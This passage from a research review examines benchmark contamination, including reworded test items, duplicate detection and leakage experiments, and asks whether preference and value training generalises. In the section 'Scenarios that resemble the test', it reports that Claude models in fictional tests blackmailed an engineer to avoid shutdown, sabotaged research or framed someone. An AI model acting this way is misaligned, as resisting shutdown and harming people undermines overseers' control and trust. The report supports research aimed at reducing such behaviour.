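For the same reason, they shouldn't carry over a precision figure from a test set with many matches. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on their judge's MBPP labels and tested it on a set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. It flagged 125 of the 140 duplicates and 3 of the 420 other pairs, so 97.7% of its flags agreed with the judge's labels. With the same error rates on outcome data where 1% of the comparisons match, its precision would be 56%.

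A second pass over the flagged pairs removes many of the false alarms. If a second judge had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 562 of the 624 true matches and 208 of the 3,778 false ones. Precision would rise to 73%, but the detector would miss 62 more true matches.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a pair that confuses one language model is likely to confuse another. If the second judge accepted a quarter of the false alarms instead of 5.5%, precision would be about 37%. Spiesberger and colleagues gave the flagged pairs to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, but also showed it the first judge's reasoning, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. A second judge that sees the first judge's reasoning is less likely to disagree with it, so it would be safer to leave the reasoning out.

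Human review, as in Park and colleagues' study, is also practical at this scale. At ten seconds per pair, one person could read all 4,402 flagged pairs in about 12 hours.

### A procedure for outcome pairs

Researchers should compare single outcomes before they compare pairs. Checking every test question in the utility-control experiment against every training question would take 26 million comparisons. They can instead identify all the rewordings with 69,378 comparisons of single outcomes, then find the repeated pairs by lookup. That is fewer calls to a language model than the 76,476 votes that produced the original labels.

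1. Extract the distinct outcomes from the questions, keeping numbers and negations, and merge exact copies.
2. Ask a model judge about every two outcomes. The instructions should require the same event, amount, direction and people or parties.
3. Give each flagged pair to a different judge without the first one's reasoning, and have a person review what remains.
4. Group the outcomes connected by confirmed matches into meaning clusters.
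5. Assign each whole cluster to training or to the test, and only then form pairs.
6. Replace each outcome with the number of its cluster, write the lower number first, and look for pairs that occur on both sides.

The fourth step can put different outcomes in one cluster when near-matches form a chain. A judge might match a kayak with a canoe, a canoe with a small boat, and a small boat with a sailing boat. Joining all connected items would then put the kayak and the sailing boat in the same cluster. Sums of money could form a similar chain, with each amount close to the next.

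A few hundred false matches can wrongly group many different outcomes together. When links fall at random among $n$ items, a single large cluster begins to form once there are more than about $n/2$ links. For 373 outcomes, that is about 187 links, fewer than the 208 false matches left after two independent passes. Real errors would fall mostly between similar outcomes, so they would more likely produce several medium-sized clusters, such as one that contains every boat.

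Researchers can find these chains without new comparisons. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A must mean the same as C, and the judge has already compared A with C. In a genuine cluster of four wordings, all six comparisons should be matches. The boat chain has four members but only three matches. A person can review each cluster with missing matches and split it into groups whose outcomes all match one another.

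How strict to be depends on what the clusters are for. When researchers divide outcomes between training and test, making clusters too large is safer than making them too small, because larger clusters keep possible rewordings on the same side. This leaves fewer clusters and a less balanced split. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for sums of money, since keeping them all on one side rules out interpolation between amounts.

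Strict clusters are better for counting repeated pairs because overlarge clusters make the measured leakage too high. If questions about $10 and $500,000 share a cluster, a test question about one amount will count as a repeat of a training question about the other.

The sixth step catches reworded and reordered pairs together. Suppose both wordings of the kayak outcome belong to cluster 12 and the photographs belong to cluster 31. A training question with "You receive a kayak." as Option A and the photographs as Option B becomes (12, 31). So does a test question with the photographs as Option A and "Someone gives you a kayak." as Option B. A question that becomes (12, 12) compares an outcome with itself, so it has no meaningful right answer and researchers should drop it.

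After training, researchers can no longer change the split, but they can still use the cluster numbers to sort the evaluation pairs into four groups (repeated, recombined, half-new and fully new) and report accuracy for each.

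## Training experiments with reworded test items

Researchers measure how much reworded test items raise a model's score by training one model on them and comparing it with one trained without them. Finding such items in the training data does not show the size of this effect. The existing experiments use tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, so their results apply to preference pairs only by analogy.

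### Training on a reworded test set

Yang and colleagues, who built the LLM decontaminator, showed early on how large the effect can be. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test item until a detector such as an n-gram search no longer found a match. For text, they changed the word order and substituted synonyms. They also reformatted large numbers and swapped abbreviations for full terms, since either can trigger an n-gram match if left unchanged. For programs, they changed the style, names and implementation. In further experiments, they translated MMLU questions into Chinese and HumanEval solutions into other programming languages.

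They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on these versions and tested them on the original items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | Before training | Trained on rewordings | Trained on translations | Trained on exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 (Chinese) | 100 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) | 100 |
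| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | Not reported | 100 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | Not reported | 100 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 (C) | 100 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) | 100 |

After training on reworded test items, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 85.9% on MMLU, even though an n-gram search of its training data would have found no matches with the test items. On HumanEval, the larger CodeLlama model trained this way beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0% at the time.

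Dividing each gain by the gain from exact copies gives the share that remains after rewording. For the 13B models, this share is 69% on MMLU, 93% on GSM8K and 70% on HumanEval. It falls to 19% when the HumanEval solutions are in C, but is 49% with a mixture of five programming languages.

Keeping the original wording of MMLU's answer options also raised scores. The 13B model scored 89.9% when Yang and colleagues reworded only the question, and 85.9% when they reworded the options too. With Chinese questions, the difference was larger, at 93.7% against 80.9%. Scores might also rise on a forced-choice question if one outcome is reworded and the other is repeated exactly.

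These figures are close to a worst case because the training data included a reworded version of every test item, and the Llama models trained on the MMLU versions 16 times. With no test items held out for comparison, the experiment cannot separate memorization of particular items from general improvement at that kind of question.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for accidental overlap. They used embeddings and a model judge to search a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 GB in total. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. These figures depend on the study's broad definition of a duplicate, but the true share for CodeForces is probably higher because the search left out 99% of the pretraining text.

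Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. Dropping the leaked problems would therefore make the test harder and lower the score, even if training on the duplicates had not helped the model. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in simulations that dropping leaked items recovers the clean score when leakage is random, but not when it depends on difficulty.

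The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the model must work out which of two suspects is guilty. But at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for reinforcement learning, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Olmo's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. However, the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so ordinary improvement could also explain the later rise.

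### Fine-tuning on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues then split each of MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items from both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so the training covered reasoning as well as answers. For each benchmark, they also chose a different test of a related skill as a control, to check for broader improvement.

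A computer program builds each MuSR mystery from a tree of facts and inferences. The researchers made some duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree, and others by also changing the facts about the innocent suspect, which didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote new Python solutions.

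| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same tree, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
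| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, replaced and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the MuSR items raised Olmo's accuracy by about 20 points, both on that half and on the held-out half. Olmo therefore gained almost nothing from training on a particular mystery, and probably learned how Claude, which wrote the training solutions, solves such mysteries. Claude gets 91.6% of them right. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini (84.0%) wrote the solutions instead, Olmo reached only about 82%.

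On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves of the test, paraphrases made little difference, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their solutions too unlike the test. Olmo had already trained on about half of the test, including many of the "unseen" puzzles, so the split was not clean.

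On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the seen tasks. Reworded versions helped on both seen and unseen tasks, and also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by 11.7 points. Each MBPP figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain on unseen tasks could be chance. The HumanEval gain suggests that the model improved at Python in general, perhaps because it practised on several different solutions to each task. This experiment also had prior contamination, since Olmo's training data contained duplicates of every MBPP task.

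Texts that resembled the benchmark items without duplicating them gave almost no gain, and on ZebraLogic they reduced performance. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication, not similarity of topic, causes the gains. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because even the closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a MuSR-like problem. A better comparison would use new mysteries from the same generator that duplicate no test item. The unseen half comes close to this, since the training data contained other mysteries but no duplicates of those items, and accuracy on them still rose by 20 points.

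The study uses the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to a benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains stop there is limited because the controls are weak. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, but guessing would score about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a moderate improvement. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control most similar to its benchmark, was the only control on which scores rose.

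### Contamination at a realistic rate

To test a more realistic number of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often they occur naturally. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to MBPP tasks were duplicates, which gives 4 duplicates of each task per 10,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned three models separately on three datasets: 10,000 ordinary examples, the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR items (four for each of the 125 seen mysteries), and the same set with 500 exact copies instead. The table shows accuracy on MuSR after ten passes through the data.

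| Model | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Clean | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Semantic duplicates | 69.4 | 62.4 | 7.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Exact copies | 75.5 | 51.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 60.4 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Semantic duplicates | 73.6 | 68.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exact copies | 99.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Clean | 62.3 | 63.3 | −1.0 |
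| Qwen3.5-9B | Semantic duplicates | 77.6 | 74.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Exact copies | 100.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 |

All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries after training with semantic duplicates than after clean training. The result for Olmo is the least secure. Its clean and contaminated versions were level after five passes, and about half of the final gap arose because the clean version then got worse. All three models also started at 50% to 55% accuracy, close to chance when there are two suspects, so part of the gain may come from learning how to approach the task.

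The amount of duplication is realistic for one item but high for a whole benchmark, because all 125 seen mysteries had duplicates, which together made up 5% of the training data. The duplication rate also comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises recur often. The search found only a few duplicates per CodeForces problem and none for MuSR.

### Why leaked and unleaked items can score alike

Researchers often estimate inflation by comparing a model's accuracy on the leaked and unleaked items of one benchmark. This comparison misses part of the inflation when training on duplicates also raises accuracy on the unleaked items. If training raises accuracy by $s$ points on every item and by a further $d$ points on the leaked ones, the comparison detects only $d$ of the $s+d$ points gained on the leaked items.

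In the experiment above, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the seen half by 16.9, 13.2 and 15.3 points over clean training, but the differences between the two halves were only 7.0, 4.7 and 2.9 points. Someone who had only the contaminated models, and so could only compare the halves, would have missed between 59% and 81% of the gain. Exact copies produced differences of 24 to 34 points between the halves, which would be easy to notice.

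Researchers disagree about whether $s$ counts as inflation. Wei and colleagues treat it as part of generalization and correct only for the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues consider it a distortion because people use such benchmarks to judge general reasoning, not skill at one generator's mysteries. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different claims. A gain that extends to other MuSR mysteries is evidence that the model is good at MuSR mysteries.

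Preference tests are especially vulnerable to this problem because a random split leaves nearly every test outcome in training. This helps the model on both repeated and recombined pairs, so its results on the two differ little even if the benefit would not carry over to new outcomes. A sound comparison needs a second model trained without the test outcomes, much as the Skywork team retrained its reward models without the matched prompts.

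### Contamination that fades

Several experiments found that leaked items lose their effect as training continues. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, with exact copies of benchmark questions scattered through the text. After training on 40 tokens per parameter, a 124-million-parameter model scored 18 points higher on questions that had appeared 12 times in its training text than on held-out ones. At 300 tokens per parameter, the difference had disappeared.

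When the copies appeared only early in training, about 100 further tokens of new text per parameter erased the effect of even 144 copies. Some of the effect remained if the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same pattern of forgetting in a similar experiment, although the effect of 144 copies stayed statistically significant.

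Bordt and colleagues also added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of this gain vanished over the next 13% of the remaining training. They measured the gain against the uncontaminated model, so it included any improvement shared by all questions. The experiments with small models subtracted accuracy on held-out questions from accuracy on leaked ones, which cancels out any shared improvement.

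*Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens that included planted test items. The same number of copies of an item generally had less effect in the larger corpus. When the researchers planted items only in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them.

Two other results in *Hubble* conflict more directly with the fine-tuning experiments. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions still failed on the original questions. Training on planted items mostly did not improve accuracy on a benchmark's other items, and it lowered accuracy on the other items in WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

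Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, training on the original wording and testing on a new one. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text that included copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy on the original problems jumped to its ceiling at around 100 copies, but accuracy on reworded problems was practically zero, the same as for models trained on no copies.

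Differences in model ability and training probably explain much of the conflict. Yang et al. and Spiesberger et al. fine-tuned models with at least 7 billion parameters, which could already recognize most rewordings, and tested them immediately afterwards. The small models in the MATH experiment could solve almost none of the problems without training on copies of them, and may have been too weak to connect two wordings of the same problem. Limited ability is a less likely explanation for the larger *Hubble* model, but planted text made up at most 0.08% of the tokens in the main *Hubble* runs, whereas Yang et al. trained their models only on rewordings.

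A preference edit is closer to the fine-tuning experiments because it usually comes at the end of training, and researchers test the model straight afterwards, before the effect of any leaked items can fade. In the utility-control experiment, the model saw each outcome about 110 times on average over two passes through the training questions. Further training on other data might reduce that effect, but it could also undo the intended change in preferences.

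### From right answers to preferences

Mysteries and programming tasks have right answers and methods for finding them, and the worked solutions gave Olmo practice in those methods. In the utility-control experiment, which edited preferences, Mazeika and colleagues trained the model only to choose between A and B. The model could learn general tendencies in the simulated citizens' votes, but it had no worked reasoning to copy. Gains on completely new preference items may therefore be smaller than the gains on MuSR.

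A one-letter answer, however, should be easy to remember. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well a model reproduced memorized solutions when it picked words partly at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. With 316 copies in training, accuracy fell by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for solutions of 400 tokens.

The invented biographies in *Hubble* may be the closest analogy, because a made-up person's birthplace is as arbitrary as an assembly's vote. After training on several paraphrases of each biography, models could recall such details when prompted with new wording. When given only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled them better than a model trained on exact copies, provided that each biography appeared many times. This suggests that a trained preference could carry over to new wordings even though MMLU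 answers did not. But recalling a fact about a named person is different from comparing two outcomes.

### An experiment with planted outcomes

No published experiment appears to have planted reworded outcome pairs in preference training and measured how much they raise the score. The utility-control data would suit such an experiment. After merging any rewordings among the 373 outcomes, researchers could hold out 150 and train on pairs of the rest (223 if no outcomes needed merging).

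They would then randomly divide the reserved outcomes into 75 to plant in training and 75 to keep out of it. Each group forms 2,775 test pairs. Without random assignment, the planted outcomes might be easier to rank to begin with. Wei and colleagues recommend planting test items at random for a similar reason, since researchers cannot otherwise separate the effect of leakage from other differences between items.

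Each version of the model would train on 10,196 questions, with planted questions replacing ordinary ones. In the versions below, each planted outcome or its altered form appears in 16 questions.

| Version | Planted questions | What a comparison with the clean version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | – |
| Exact outcomes | 1,200, each with one planted outcome in its test wording and one ordinary training outcome | Item leakage of single outcomes |
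| Reworded outcomes | The same 1,200, with the planted outcomes reworded | Paraphrase leakage of single outcomes |
| Reworded pairs | 600, each with two planted outcomes, both reworded | Paraphrase leakage of whole pairs |
| Near misses | 1,200, with the planted outcomes altered, such as "You receive a canoe." for the kayak | Similarity without the same meaning |

The effect of leakage is a version's accuracy on pairs of planted outcomes minus the clean version's accuracy on the same pairs. The same difference, calculated for the 75 outcomes kept out of training, is a measure of the shared gain $s$. For the version with reworded pairs, researchers should report accuracy on the 600 repeated test pairs separately from accuracy on the other 2,175, which only pair planted outcomes in new combinations.

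Reworded questions should keep the votes of the originals, because a new group of six simulated citizens could produce a different majority by chance. Near misses need new votes, since they describe different outcomes.

Researchers should also test the unedited model on both wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail on a question but succeed on its paraphrase, or the reverse. If an edited model does better on one wording than the other, the gap may have existed before training.

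Researchers could measure how the effect depends on repetition by varying the number of questions per planted outcome, for example from 1 to 64. They would need to train a separate model for each number, because in a single model, gains from heavily repeated outcomes could spread to the others. Schaeffer and colleagues trained separate models for each number of copies to get tighter control, though this took more compute.

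Because each group contains only 75 outcomes, researchers should also swap the two groups and repeat the experiment. The extra computing time should be manageable, since Spiesberger and colleagues needed about 5 to 8 hours on one processor for each of their realistic-rate runs, which made ten passes over 10,000 examples.

Researchers can also choose target preferences freely, which allows a test that would make little sense in mathematics. They could give the planted outcomes random positions in the ranking and train a model on answers that follow it. A model that had learned only the assembly's outlook would then score about 50% on pairs of planted outcomes, so a higher score after training on rewordings would have to come from the planted answers. The test would measure how well a trained preference carries over to a different wording, but not how much leakage inflates scores on an ordinary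 test, where the unedited model already gives many of the target answers.

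## Value and opinion training tested on unseen questions

A model that has adopted new values should apply them to questions unlike those in its training. Some researchers check this by testing a trained model on questions that are less and less similar to its training items, from close variants to separate surveys and different kinds of task. If scores drop steeply as similarity decreases, this suggests that the score on familiar items overstates how much the model's values changed. Most of these studies train on conversations or survey answers instead of forced-choice questions, and few describe checking their test questions for reworded training items.

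### Scenarios that resemble the test

Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its main test measures how often the model misbehaves, averaged over three scenarios in which it has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model decides what to write and do in each scenario, rather than choosing between fixed options.

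The researchers began with training material close to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that, like those in the test, gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI refused to act unethically. For another version, they added instructions about ethics and openness to the prompt when generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The AI made the same decisions in these responses but reasoned more about its values.

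They also built a dataset much less like the test. In this dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI gives a considered answer without having to act.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 29 million | About 3% |
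| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice dialogues | 3 million | About 1% |

The last figure follows from the 28-fold efficiency gain that Kutasov and colleagues report for the same improvement, since 85 million is about 28 times 3 million.

Training on the right decisions alone reduced misbehaviour by only a third, even though every transcript showed an AI turning down a temptation very like the ones in the test. If copying trained answers were enough, the reduction should have been much larger. The quality of the responses mattered more than their resemblance to the test, and the same was true of the advice dialogues. In the last step of producing those dialogues, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values Claude should have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

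The model trained on the advice dialogues and the one trained on the 85 million tokens of similar scenarios did about equally well in the main test. The model trained on advice performed best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, so the main test alone would not have shown the difference in safety between the two.

A separate experiment used training text that was even less similar to the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so leaked answers probably don't explain the drop.

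Kutasov and colleagues also compare released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the similar scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic also changed the later models' training documents, reinforcement-learning environments and rewards. These changes could also have contributed to the difference, so the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

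### Survey answers

Survey studies are closer in form to the utility-control experiment, which trained a model to match the votes of simulated citizens. They train a model to match the share of people who choose each lettered answer. Each survey question stands alone, so a held-out question is new to the model unless training includes a rewording. But the model is learning to predict other people's opinions, so a good result does not show that its own preferences changed.

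Suh and colleagues held out whole surveys. Their training data, SubPOP, comes from 53 rounds of a Pew Research Center panel survey. One of their tests, OpinionQA, uses 14 other rounds of the same panel. The other has 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

The Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, multiplied by how far it would have to move along the answer scale. Training reduced this distance for Llama-2-7B from 0.173 to 0.106 on OpinionQA and from 0.206 to 0.121 on the General Social Survey. Before training, the model was barely better than giving every answer the same probability, which gives distances of 0.178 and 0.208. Two samples of the same human respondents differ by about 0.03.

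Across four models, the reductions were 32–40% on OpinionQA and 39–42% on the General Social Survey, compared with prompting the untrained model in the same format. The models therefore improved about as much on another institution's questions as on Pew's. The paper gives 46% as the upper figure for OpinionQA, but its results table supports no more than 40% against the best prompt.

Suh and colleagues searched for reworded questions between SubPOP and OpinionQA, using the similarity threshold described earlier. They do not state that they removed the matches, and they do not describe a similar search for the General Social Survey.

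Some subjects also appear in both training and test data, even though whole rounds were held out. The test set, OpinionQA, includes a round on gender and leadership and the 2021 edition of a survey on global attitudes. The training set, SubPOP, includes a later round on gender and leadership and the 2022 and 2023 editions of the global survey. The two OpinionQA rounds with these close counterparts in training supply 124 of its 494 questions, or about a quarter.

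With a random quarter of the training data, three of the models still achieved 72–78% of the full gain on OpinionQA. This is evidence that leaked questions didn't cause the improvement only if Suh and colleagues sampled whole questions. In that case, if the gain had depended on one reworded training question for each test question, removing three quarters of the questions should have removed most of it. If they instead sampled combinations of questions and groups of people, a random quarter would still include nearly every question, because each question is paired with 22 groups.

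In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that new questions were harder for the models than new countries. They trained seven models on 150 questions from the World Values Survey, with answers from 46 countries. For the test, they held out some countries and about 60 questions, which they separated by topic. They report no search for reworded questions.

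The table below averages their results for the two groups of countries not in training, so that its two halves differ only in the questions. Each score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Trained questions, before | After | New questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna1.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna1.5-13B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
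| Llama3-8B-Base | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

In an example from Cao and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct's scores after training differ by about 0.10 between seen and new questions, but the new questions were already harder for it by 0.07 before training. A drop on new questions therefore means little without the scores from before training.

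Results also differed greatly between models. Both Vicuna models and the base Llama model gained about 0.1 on trained questions but no more than about 0.03 on new ones. The Qwen models did about as well on new questions as on trained ones. Llama3-8B-Instruct gained far more on new questions than the base version, but both ended at 0.78. The instruction-tuned version probably gained more because it started with a much worse score. A model that puts too much probability on one answer can improve on almost any question by spreading that probability across the other answers, without learning anything about opinions.

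Even on trained questions, much of the gain did not depend on the prompt naming the right country. The trained Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.89 with the right country and 0.83 with a randomly chosen one, compared with 0.65 before training. The model could have achieved most of the gain by learning one typical set of answers for each question, much as a program can predict recombined pairs from one score per outcome.

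*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) reused these splits and found a similar contrast for Llama3-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's divergence from the real answers by 0.09 for new populations but by only 0.02 for new questions. The paper's method adds a stage that trains the model on how answers shift between groups, such as rural and urban respondents. It reduced the divergence on new questions by a further 0.02.

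They also tested reusing the training answers as the prediction, a baseline that such studies often omit. When the test used the same questions as the training data, this baseline had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135. Ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.119 and 0.139, depending on the model, so it added little over copying the training answers.

The smallest drop in performance from training to test questions comes from a random split. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) divided 1,506 OpinionQA questions at random and trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of them. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training, then fell to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. Jo does not report checking for reworded questions, so the near-equal scores could mean either that the model learned to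 predict opinions in general or that many test questions closely resembled training questions.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination showed an improvement, and two of the largest came from training on COVID or politics and testing on trust in institutions. These topics are plausibly related, but some of the improvement, even on distant topics, may come only from better-judged confidence. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence by one fixed factor reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, about half the reduction from training.

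The gains reported in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) also look smaller against a simple baseline. Ziaei trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 points. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.4% to about 53%, but always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 57.9%. Its answers varied only half as much as those of real respondents, and only 11% as much for Nigeria, so higher accuracy on unseen questions can come with a poorer picture of what people think.

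### Preference edits since 2025

Few published studies train a model on forced choices and then test it on held-out ones. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the preferences of 100 invented agents. Each agent chooses between two options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators, and has a random weight for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models trained on 50 choices per agent, then made 50 choices between new options. The weights that best fit these new choices correlated with the agents' assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

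Because the weights were random, the models could not have relied on common opinions about condos. But a program that fits five numbers per agent, with no general knowledge of condos, could also succeed. Plunkett and colleagues also ran a harder test, asking the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50, although the training data contained only choices. The untrained models' answers correlated with the same weights at 0.10 and −0.01. Memorizing answers to particular choices would not produce this result, so the models must have learned something more general about each agent.

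Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used ratings instead of choices. They wrote 594 descriptions of ten basic values, such as achievement and security, and had three models rate each description from 1 to 6. They then trained a separate version of each model for each value, to rate every description of that value 1 and keep the original ratings for the rest. On held-out descriptions, the ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while the others changed by 0.18 to 0.56.

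This test is easier than it looks. All descriptions of a value had the same target, so the model only had to recognize which value a new description expressed. The test also reused the prompt templates from training.

A more distant test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers labelled the verdict that someone who cared little about the relevant value would give, then measured how far each model's probabilities moved towards it. The average shifts were 5.1%, 10.6% and 18.5% for the three models.

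The table compares these two studies with the utility-control experiment. It is not a complete list of such edits.

| Study | Trained on | Unit held out | Check for rewordings | Result on seen outcomes | Result on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Forced choices between outcomes | Questions | Not reported | Agreement rose from 73.2% to 90.6% | Not reported |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Forced choices between options with five attributes | Pairs of options | Not reported | Correlation of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights | Not reported for new kinds of option |
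| Nie and colleagues | Ratings of value descriptions | Descriptions | Not reported | Not reported | Ratings fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points; Reddit verdicts shifted by 5.1% to 18.5% |

In the first two rows, "seen" means that the outcomes or attributes appeared in training, but the test combined them in new ways. No row has a figure in both of the last two columns, so we cannot tell from these studies how much weaker an edit is on new outcomes than on seen ones. A test on new kinds of option would make little sense in Plunkett and colleagues' study, because an agent's weights for condos are random and cannot be used to predict its weights for refrigerators.

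*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives a better example of how to split the data. The researchers fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks and trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts those utilities from the model's internal activations. They evaluated the probe on separate tasks to avoid leakage. They also compared it with a baseline that uses only an encoding of the task's text, to check whether the tasks' content could explain the predictions. They then tested whether pushing the activations in the probe's direction changes the model's choices.

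The distance between training and evaluation pairs is easiest to measure when outcomes are numerical. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) and *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) both use pairs of gambles, each defined by its payoffs and their probabilities. Two gambles are identical if those numbers match, even if the prompts describe them differently. Researchers could hold out a range of probabilities from training and plot accuracy against distance from the training range.

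Training and evaluation pairs can also overlap when a model is trained on one value at a time. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) takes response pairs from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and scores every pair for each of 66 values, so the same pair can be relevant to several values. A test of whether training on honesty also affects fairness, for example, would need to exclude pairs that appear in both the honesty training set and the fairness evaluation set.

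### Leaked answers or a narrow change

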